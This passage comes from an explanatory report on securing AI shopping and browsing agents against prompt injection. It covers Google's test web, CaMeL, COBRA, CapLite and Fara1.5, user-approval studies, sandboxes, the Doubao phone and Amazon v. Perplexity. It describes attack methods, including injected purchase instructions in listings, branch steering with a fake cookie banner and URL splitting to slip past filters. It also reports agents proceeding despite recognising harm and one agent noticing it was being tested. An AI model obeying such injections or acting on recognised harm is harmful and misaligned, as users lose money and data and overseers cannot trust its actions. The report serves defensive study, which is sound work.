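Google has explained how it tests these protections, but its accounts give no attack success rate. Parker says Google measures the rate internally to judge changes to the system. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a private imitation of the web, with thousands of simulated sites, where engineers can plant injections in text, images or accessibility labels at any step of a task. The agent sometimes detected that it was being tested, which could skew the results, so Google now serves the fake pages at real addresses. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome's AI agents* (2026), the system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day per engineer, over 30 times what an engineer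 could produce by hand.

The best outside evidence is Zenity's August 2026 demonstration. Of the five companies' products, SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* judged only Chrome favorably. The researchers could get Gemini to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces for it to reassemble, but they still got it to delete servers in a cloud account. SC Media also reports that Google patched every flaw Zenity had reported, and that the researchers couldn't get Gemini to interfere with local files. The claim about local files is hard to reconcile with Zenity's own write-up, which lists taking control of the user's computer through Gemini.

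### How CaMeL works

Chrome's critic is partly based on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that enforces a stricter separation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. The reading model extracts information from untrusted content but can't use any tools. The interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from and checks each tool call against a security policy.

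Suppose the user asks an agent to send a receipt to their accountant. The program looks up the accountant's address, has the reading model find the order number and sends the email. If the receipt contains an instruction to delete the user's contacts, the agent doesn't delete them, because the program has no step for doing so. If the attacker gets the reading model to return a stranger's address, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the receipt, and the policy can forbid sending anything there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that simply permits email, where an injection could still send private data in a plausible message.

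CaMeL's designers built it for agents that call functions with clear meanings, such as sending an email to a named recipient, but a browsing agent mostly clicks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. CaMeL's interpreter can't determine the click's effect from its coordinates.

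The planning model also has to write its program in advance, without seeing the page, so it must prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and unfamiliar layouts. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to plan this way. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for function-calling tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

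Attackers can exploit those branches. They can't add a step to the program, but they can show the reading model something false that sends the program down a harmful branch it already contains, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, they put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because the program included a step for dismissing cookie banners.

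Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a benchmark of 101 tasks to measure the problem. Branch steering and related attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with separate planning and reading models, so the separation barely helped. Their system, COBRA, also limits what each branch can do, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. It enforces these limits on the web request that a click produces, because software can check the request's destination and named fields. With COBRA, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of the task success of the two-model design without these limits.

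COBRA's perfect score is weaker evidence of safety for the charger errand, because an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke a limit in force at that moment. If a seller exaggerates a charger's wattage, buying it may break no limit, since the plan is to buy a charger that fits and costs at most $45, and the listing claims to meet both conditions. COBRA also needs a user-approved description of the site's operations to check individual fields. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts.

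### How CapLite works

A fully local agent has a further difficulty with CaMeL, because a small model would have to write the program. Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that the model never writes its own security rules. It works in five steps:

1. Fixed rules sort the agent's functions into those that only read and those that change something, using the verbs in their names and descriptions. CapLite blocks any function it can't classify. The rules also identify sensitive values, such as recipients, amounts, item identifiers and web addresses.
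2. The model reads the user's request and the list of functions, and commits to the changes it will make. It leaves a placeholder for anything it still has to look up. Nothing it reads later can add a change or reorder the list.
3. The model gathers information with read-only functions. This is where it may meet hostile text.
4. Software extracts possible values from that information, and the model chooses one for each placeholder. For a sensitive value, the software offers only candidates that also appear in the user's request.
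5. Before each change, ordinary code checks that every sensitive value exactly matches something the user wrote. If one is missing, the agent asks the user.

Hostile text can still affect what the agent looks up, the dates it uses, the wording of its messages and its final answer. But it can't add a payment or redirect one to an account the user didn't name, even if the model tries to follow the injected instructions.

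Xu and colleagues compared the exact match in the last step with a looser rule that accepted any item whose description matched the user's words. Under the looser rule, attackers planted items with the right description, such as a file with the expected name, and succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts. Under the exact rule, they failed in all 104. A seller could try the same attack by copying the name of a well-known charger.

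### Five defences on small models

Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with CaMeL and three other defences on the 15 models, most of them small, that they had also tested without defences. They used the same AgentDojo tasks and fixed attacks as in those tests, and each defence used the same model for every role.

| Defence | What the model writes | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
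|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permitted actions | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence and a checklist of values | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which code then checks | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

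CaMeL let through only 20 attacks, 17 of them on a single model, but small models often couldn't write a program that ran. On eight of the 15 models, the program failed in more than 15% of runs. Granite-4.2-8B had the highest failure rate, 68%, because it returned no code. CaMeL let these models try up to ten times to repair their programs, which is partly why it used more than five times as many tokens as CapLite. Generating the extra tokens takes time and drains the battery on a laptop or phone.

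CaMeL is the better choice in some cases that the averages don't show. Gemma-4-12B, which usually wrote working programs, completed 55.5% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 42.0% with CapLite. A CaMeL program can act on each record in a list, while CapLite's plan can't repeat a step or change based on what the agent finds.

CapLite stopped every attack but lowered task success under attack from 50.2% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from poor planning. In 43% of the ordinary tasks that failed, the model had committed to the wrong changes or left out one that the task needed. Another 8% to 12% of failures came from requests for confirmation that nobody was there to answer. Some of those tasks could succeed with a real user.

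CapLite gets some of its security by refusing to use information the agent has found. When Xu and colleagues removed the final check for eight of the models, success on ordinary tasks rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, but 106 of 7,432 attacks got through. When they let the model add changes after reading untrusted content, 53 attacks got through.

The count of successful attacks also leaves out one AgentDojo attack, whose only goal is to get a particular sentence into the agent's answer. In Xu and colleagues' example, the sentence was in a hostile travel review, and CapLite repeated it in its answer. CaMeL avoided this because its planning model never read the review. If a user asks which charger to buy and then orders it themselves, CapLite does not protect them from a seller who plants a recommendation.

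### Why a model's own rules let attacks through

Progent's software reliably checks every action against a policy, but the agent's model writes that policy. If the model permits payments to any account, the software will approve a payment to the attacker. The model also updates the policy after each successful tool call, when it may already have read hostile text.

Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. No attacks succeeded on the other four models with DRIFT, but they completed fewer than 10% of tasks under attack, so they were safe mainly because they did so little. On Llama-3.1-8B, two of the defences increased the number of successful attacks, from 33 with no defence to 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard.

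Progent's policies were often both too strict and too loose. Depending on the model, they blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents attempted under attack, yet they still let some of the attackers' changes through. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate with Progent was 3.0% for the smallest model and 14.2% for the largest, though the largest was also easier to hijack without a defence.

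A mistake in a CaMeL program does less damage than a mistake in a Progent policy, which can allow an attack. The program has to run before anything can happen, so a mistake in it usually makes the user's task fail.

### The charger under CapLite's rules

Xu and colleagues didn't test a shopping site, so this example only illustrates how their rules would apply. If a marketplace offered a function called "purchase", CapLite would treat it as one that makes a change, because "purchase" is on its list of verbs. "Buy" isn't on the list, so CapLite would block a function whose name and description both began with that word.

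The model reads the user's request for a charger costing at most $45 and commits to one purchase, with a placeholder for the product. It then searches the marketplace and reads the listings, including one with an instruction for any AI to buy three. That instruction can't add two more purchases, because the model has already committed to one, and it can't change the quantity to three, because the user never mentioned that number.

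CapLite can't complete the order by itself, though. The product identifier is a sensitive value that appears only in the search results, so the agent has to ask the user to confirm it. The agent might also have to ask about the quantity, since the user wrote "a laptop charger" and not the number 1.

The price limit fits these rules badly because CapLite checks whether values match, not whether one is below another. If the purchase function required a price, a price of $40 would fail the check because the user wrote 45. If the function didn't require a price, no code would enforce the limit, and the user would have to notice a total above it.

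So CapLite would stop the order for three chargers but leave the user to choose between a good charger and a bad one. That seems right, since nothing in the request determines which to buy. But the user would have to choose based on a title and wattage that the seller wrote.

Using CapLite on a real marketplace would also require more than a new list of verbs because ordinary web pages, unlike AgentDojo, don't give agents functions with labelled fields. Either the marketplace would have to offer such functions, or the agent's software would have to check web requests, as COBRA does.

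### Critical points in Fara1.5

Fara1.5, Microsoft's small browsing model, relies on its training to stop and ask the user at what Awadallah and colleagues call critical points. At these points, the agent lacks personal information it needs, the request is ambiguous, or the next action can't be undone and the user hasn't approved it. They trained the model on examples in which an agent could question a simulated user, leaving out those where the agent reached a critical point and didn't handle it correctly.

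The model card for the 27-billion-parameter version, in a copy published by the hosting company FriendliAI, lists actions that should make the model stop, including entering a card number or delivery details, completing a purchase, sending an email and signing in to an account. But the model should go ahead if the user has explicitly authorized the action. Our user told the agent to buy a charger, and the agent could reasonably treat that as permission to place the order. It might then buy the wrong charger without asking, which would not break any of its instructions.

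Nothing in Fara1.5 guarantees that it will ask the user when it should. The same model reads the seller's text and decides whether it has reached a critical point. An attacker could write on the page that the user has already approved the order, or make the last step look like a harmless "continue" button. According to the model card, injections in page content can mislead the model. Injected text has already defeated a similar written rule in Atlas. Awadallah and colleagues' announcement gives no figure for how often Fara1.5 stops when it should, with or without an attack.

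Other agents' behaviour is a reason for caution. *SEAM* (2026) found that computer-use agents usually saw the evidence that an action would do harm and recognized the harm, but often went ahead anyway. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in a shopping cart and still proceeded to checkout. In the same study, two agents built specifically to use computers, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's, stopped to ask the user before sensitive steps, while general models running in the Browser Use framework did not, so training and product design make a difference. But the study tested 2025 systems, on pages that used manipulative design without injected commands.

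A developer could have the agent's software block the payment step until the user approves it. The software would need a reliable way to recognize that step.

### Do people notice a bad action?

Chrome, CapLite and Fara1.5 all leave some decisions to the user, who may not make them well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or reject 960 actions proposed by an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The file's name and recipient looked fine.

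Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

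With an ordinary short prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

People would probably do worse at home than the volunteers did, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while a shopper might approve hundreds of honest purchases before seeing a dishonest one. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit.

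Watching the agent work has mixed effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people did some tasks themselves on pages with manipulative designs and watched recordings of Operator doing others. Compared with doing the task themselves, watching Operator led to better results on ten of the 16 tasks, the same on four and worse on two. Watching helped largely because people stopped whenever the agent did something unexpected. But they noticed fewer of the manipulations when they watched, because they concentrated on what the agent had chosen. One participant accepted a pack of trash bags and realized only on revisiting the site that the bags might be too small. A user could similarly fail to notice that the charger doesn't fit.

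Long activity logs, such as the one Chrome displays, don't solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies of a computer-use agent that people missed small but important errors in a detailed record of the agent's steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident even as they overlooked faults that caused no visible failure. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had compromised and found that many were vulnerable to deception. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to check.

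Software can make some of these decisions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It blocks an action if the action breaks the user's limits or if the record of what the agent has done is incomplete. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the monitor reduced the share of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When part of the record was missing, it blocked far more legitimate work.

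For the charger, software could check the total and quantity against the user's request and confirm that the delivery address was the usual one. The confirmation screen could then focus on the product, showing the charger beside the laptop's power requirement and one or two alternatives. The user would be more likely to notice that a 30-watt charger was too weak for a 65-watt laptop, if the listing gave the true wattage.

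## What can operating systems, sandboxes and marketplaces enforce?

Operating systems and sandboxes can keep a hijacked agent away from the user's files and other apps, but they can't protect an account the user has asked the agent to use. The marketplace decides what a signed-in customer can do, so it can enforce limits that hold even when a seller has fooled the agent. So far, Amazon and Taobao have put more visible effort into blocking outside agents than into setting such limits.

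### Containers and separate accounts on a desktop

Microsoft's MagenticLite runs its browser in a Docker container, an isolated environment. According to the Fara1.5 model card on FriendliAI, the browser can't reach the computer's files or its environment variables, which are settings that sometimes contain access keys. The user can also restrict the browser to a list of permitted sites, watch each action live, read a full log and pause the agent at any point.

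These controls would have stopped some of the attacks on other agents. In *Mind the Web*, a planted comment made an agent open a system file on the user's computer and send it to the attacker. A browser in a container couldn't have opened that file, and an allowlist containing only the marketplace would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server. The allowlist would also block the home router's settings page, which an agent in a container can often still reach.

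The container covers only the browser, though. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite* describes an application that works with the user's local files as well as the web. A second model, MagenticBrain, plans, writes code and uses the terminal. If the browser model repeated a hostile instruction in its report to MagenticBrain, the instruction would reach the part of the system that handles files. This is a guess based on the design, not a demonstrated attack.

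A container also doesn't protect the marketplace account once the user signs in inside it. The agent can then access the delivery address, order history and saved card in the same browser where it reads the hostile listing. The list of permitted sites can't exclude the marketplace, because the agent needs it to buy the charger. Blocking every other site wouldn't fully prevent data theft, since the agent could type the user's address into a public review or a question to the seller.

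Microsoft's advice acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it. The model card says not to give the agent credentials or personal information unless absolutely required, yet it lists shopping among the model's main uses, and Microsoft Research advertises better handling of sites that need a login. A cautious user could have the agent find a charger while signed out, then sign in and buy it themselves. This protects the account, but marketplace content could still manipulate which charger the agent chooses.

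Anyone who runs Fara1.5 without MagenticLite has to supply the container and the other controls themselves. The model's listed safety tests cover jailbreaks, harmful content, groundedness and copyright, but not prompt injections in web pages.

In late 2025, Microsoft began previewing separate Windows accounts for agents. Each agent works on its own desktop, called an agent workspace, while the user continues working on theirs. Windows can then apply its normal file permissions to the agent and record its actions separately from the user's. The preview was off by default, and agents could request access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads, where many people keep sensitive files such as tax returns. An agent that signs in to the user's marketplace account from its own Windows account can still access the address and card saved there.

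### Gemini's virtual phone

On Android, Gemini's screen automation opens apps in a virtual phone environment on the device, so it can fill a shopping cart while the user does something else. In mid-2026 it was a beta feature for selected apps on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones, and only in the United States and Korea. The table combines information from Google's help page at that time and its post *Android's Agentic Future*, which also announced features not yet released.

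| Protection | How it works | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited app access | Google designed Gemini to use only the apps and actions relevant to the task | Available |
| Handover to the user | Gemini may pause so that the user enters a password or payment details, or places the order | Available |
| Confirmation | Gemini "aims to ask" before sending a message or changing a delivery address | Available |
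| Live view | The user can watch, stop or take over, and can't dismiss the notification while Gemini works | Available |
| Permission for each app | The user turns automation on for individual apps | Promised for later in 2026 |
| Activity history | Android shows which assistants ran in the last 24 hours and which apps they used | Promised "soon" |
| New injection safeguards | Android adds protections similar to those in Chrome's auto browse | In development |

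According to Google's post, Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows. But the help page described a single permission for all screen automation, which the user could set to always allow, ask every time or refuse. A user who wanted Gemini to order groceries but never open a marketplace would have needed the promised setting for individual apps.

The agent on the virtual phone uses accounts that already hold the user's data. For example, one of Google's suggested requests is to reorder the user's last coffee, which would need the user's order history. So this design, like the container, limits which apps a hijacked agent can use but not what it can do in the account it is using.

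Having the user place the order is probably the most valuable protection for the charger errand, because they can then see the total and the address. If they don't complete the order, the items may stay in the cart, so two extra chargers could be included in the next purchase.

It's also unclear how strictly Android enforces the handover. Google's help page says Gemini "may" pause, and lists buying something without permission among its possible mistakes. A firm block in software would rule out that mistake, so at least part of the protection seems to depend on Gemini detecting that it has reached the final step.

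### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gave its Doubao agent much broader access by building it into a phone's operating system. The phone, ZTE's Nubia M153, went on sale in China on December 1, 2025, at first only to developers and people in the industry. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that Doubao had an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally reserve for their own system components. Technicians said this let it read the screen and simulate the user's taps.

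A phone maker can exempt its own software from Android's isolation of apps. An app on the M153 phone couldn't distinguish the user's taps from those of the Doubao assistant. The assistant could operate the app without an interface or consent from the app's developer.

Apps began restricting the Doubao assistant within days. On December 3, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when Doubao tried to operate it, and two large banks told customers through their apps to turn the assistant off. The shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked it, according to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026). WeChat said it had done nothing special and that the phone had probably triggered its existing security checks.

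Doubao's team replied that there was no hacking, because the user had to authorize the assistant before it could operate the phone. It said the assistant wouldn't make payments or verify identity on the user's behalf, and wouldn't store screen content in the cloud for training. Screen content still went to ByteDance, however. Sacks cites an industry expert who said that the phone uploaded an image of each step to the cloud for tasks that required planning, though the servers didn't keep it. By this account, the phone's assistant is a hybrid agent, even though it is part of the operating system. A user also posted a video in which their bank balance appeared on other devices signed in to Doubao.

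The blocks forced ByteDance and ZTE to withdraw some features, according to Singapore Management University (SMU). In September 2026, ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao Phone Assistant on a new phone, the NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports that phone control was still in beta and that ByteDance had promised to respect apps that refused it.

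The Screen Automation Execution Protocol now lets developers state whether they allow automation of whole apps, individual pages or particular actions. By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). They included Taobao, Alipay, WeChat and several banking apps. Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounted for 65 of the 151, and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, for 23. ByteDance updates the list every week.

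There is good reason to think these companies are trying to prevent fraud, since a bank that can't distinguish the agent from its customer can't tell when someone has hijacked the agent. On the day the first phone launched, a Chinese industry committee published guidelines prohibiting agents from imitating the user to get past an app's verification. The committee favoured requiring permission from both the user and the app, though such a system would take time to build.

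The companies also have money at stake. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at SMU, expects agents to reduce the time people spend in apps and therefore the apps' advertising income. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University compared the Doubao phone to someone taking a bite of another person's cake. ByteDance also runs a shopping business on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, so Taobao has reason to worry that a ByteDance agent might send Taobao's customers there.

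The list of refusals doesn't include reasons, but who is on it suggests that both explanations are right. Banks have an obvious fraud problem. The AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which also refused, compete with Doubao and face much less risk from unauthorized payments. Marketplaces have a fraud problem and also compete with Doubao.

The refusal stops dishonest Taobao listings from hijacking this phone's agent, but only by preventing the agent from shopping on Taobao at all. This protection also depends on ByteDance keeping its promise. An open-source agent that controls the phone through the debugging bridge wouldn't have to check ByteDance's list.

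Operating systems could at least withdraw an agent's access when its task ends. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones whose AI agents used Android's accessibility permissions to read and operate other apps. Some phones turned those permissions off after each task, while others left them on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In a similar dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a hybrid agent that shops in the user's own signed-in browser. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, says that Comet identified itself to Amazon's site as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and by Amazon's account, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block.

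Amazon argues that Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection, which puts customers' accounts at risk. It also argues that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Finally, it argues that Perplexity disguises the agent, which prevents Amazon from monitoring it and managing the danger.

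According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity answered that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their accounts, and so has the same permissions they do. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's complaint that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements.

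The claim that Comet is vulnerable is well supported. Guardio got it to buy a watch from a fake shop, and Zenity used it to take control of a computer. But Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* questions whether security alone explains the lawsuit, since every browser has flaws that criminals could use against Amazon's customers. Its author, who used to work at Mozilla and openly supports users' right to choose their software, points out that an agent can ignore the sponsored products Amazon is paid to display. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, which supports this point.

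In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that it had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on August 4. The main American anti-hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court considered the user to be the person accessing Amazon and Comet's assistant to be a tool. The user's browser contacted Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and returned instructions. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users into criminals.

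The decision therefore depended on where the browser ran. Under this ruling, a provider has a fairly strong defence if its agent's browser runs on the user's device, but a cloud-hosted agent contacts the shop from the provider's servers, and a court might treat that differently. Amazon had argued that Perplexity must be responsible because the agent stops working without a connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork notes that the agent would no longer need that connection if Perplexity shipped a smaller model to run on the user's computer.

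The court limited its ruling to this law and this design, and said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. On September 10 the court refused another request from Amazon to stop Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, in which it relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

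Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on December 1 that in the latest ruling, a federal judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed. One possible explanation is that Perplexity's servers play a larger part on those devices, so the August reasoning might not protect the company. The ruling doesn't mean that Amazon has won those claims.

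Amazon has blocked other agents without waiting for a final judgment. In September it blocked Meta's Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, hiding a password from the model doesn't stop a hijacked agent from using the account once it has signed in.

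### What marketplaces could do

A marketplace could scan listings and reviews for injections before publishing them. Educated Guesswork also suggests this but finds the research on detection discouraging. But a marketplace has some advantages over a guard model on a phone. It needs to check a listing only when someone changes it, so it can use a much larger model. It also knows who wrote the text, and it could delay edits from a seller who keeps rewriting a suspicious description. That would make the repeated attempts that worked well in *BrowseSafe++* slower and riskier.

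False alarms could still far outnumber real injections, as they could for a guard model on the user's device. But the marketplace could send flagged listings to a stricter second check, which a phone would have less time and power to run.

Scanning can't reveal a false wattage, but the marketplace can find evidence of it in how many buyers returned the charger. According to Kaba's letter, return rates are among the information Amazon already uses to help customers choose products. A marketplace could remove listings whose buyers often report a false specification, although the first few buyers would still get a bad charger.

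Amazon also wants agents to identify themselves. Browsers normally do this with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, but the software can put any text there. Chrome's string includes the names of older browsers for compatibility, and Vivaldi and Brave often present themselves as Chrome. Amazon says Muse didn't identify itself, but Amazon still blocked it, so the company presumably has other ways to recognize an agent.

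If agents identified themselves honestly, a marketplace could apply extra checks to them and notice when many suddenly behave strangely after reading the same listing. But companies have a strong reason not to identify their agents, because Amazon can block identified agents more easily. Identification also wouldn't show whether a particular agent had been hijacked.

Some protections don't require the marketplace to recognize agents. Amazon, for example, handles every order on its site, including the one that Atlas placed through Rufus. Before shipping to a new address, it could require the customer to approve the address on a separate device, whether a person clicked the button or an agent asked Rufus. This would annoy people who send gifts, but it would work even if the agent's developer had overlooked one of the ways an agent can place an order.

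Marketplaces could also offer agents an interface with fewer powers than the customer has. For the charger, the user could authorize one order of at most $45, delivered to the usual address, and the marketplace would reject anything else. Instructions in a review could then no longer cause the agent to buy three chargers or change the account's email address. The interface would also provide the labelled functions that CapLite needs.

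The Doubao protocol already lets Taobao allow the assistant to search and fill a cart while keeping it off the address and payment pages, but Taobao has refused it any access to the app. Alipay has gone somewhat further, with a portal that lets agents use services such as food delivery. Amazon has an interface for its affiliates, but Educated Guesswork says the terms forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping app. Varakantham suggests that agents' developers could pay for access or share revenue, which might reduce the commercial objections.

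Under these permissions, the agent would still choose the charger, so the marketplace would also have to check sellers' claims.

### Who pays for a manipulated purchase?

American courts haven't settled who bears the loss when hostile content makes an agent buy something. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the Ninth Circuit's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. The court found that the user accesses Amazon, but that finding concerns only the hacking laws and doesn't decide whether the user is responsible for what the agent buys there. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court left other claims open, including tort claims such as negligence.

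Companies try to place responsibility on users through their terms. Google's help pages for Android and Chrome both say that users are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases. These statements don't determine what a buyer can recover from the seller, marketplace or card issuer.

A user whose agent buys a $40 charger that doesn't fit would probably just return it, but how easy that is can depend on how the agent places the order. In 2024, Perplexity placed some customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which kept its software out of the customers' own accounts. Kaba's letter says this risked making returns difficult and that Perplexity agreed to stop.

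A user can't return a tablet that the agent has sent to an attacker's address. To dispute the order, the user would need a log of what the agent did before placing it. MagenticLite's log could help, but the activity history that Google promised for Android would show only that Gemini had used the marketplace's app that day.
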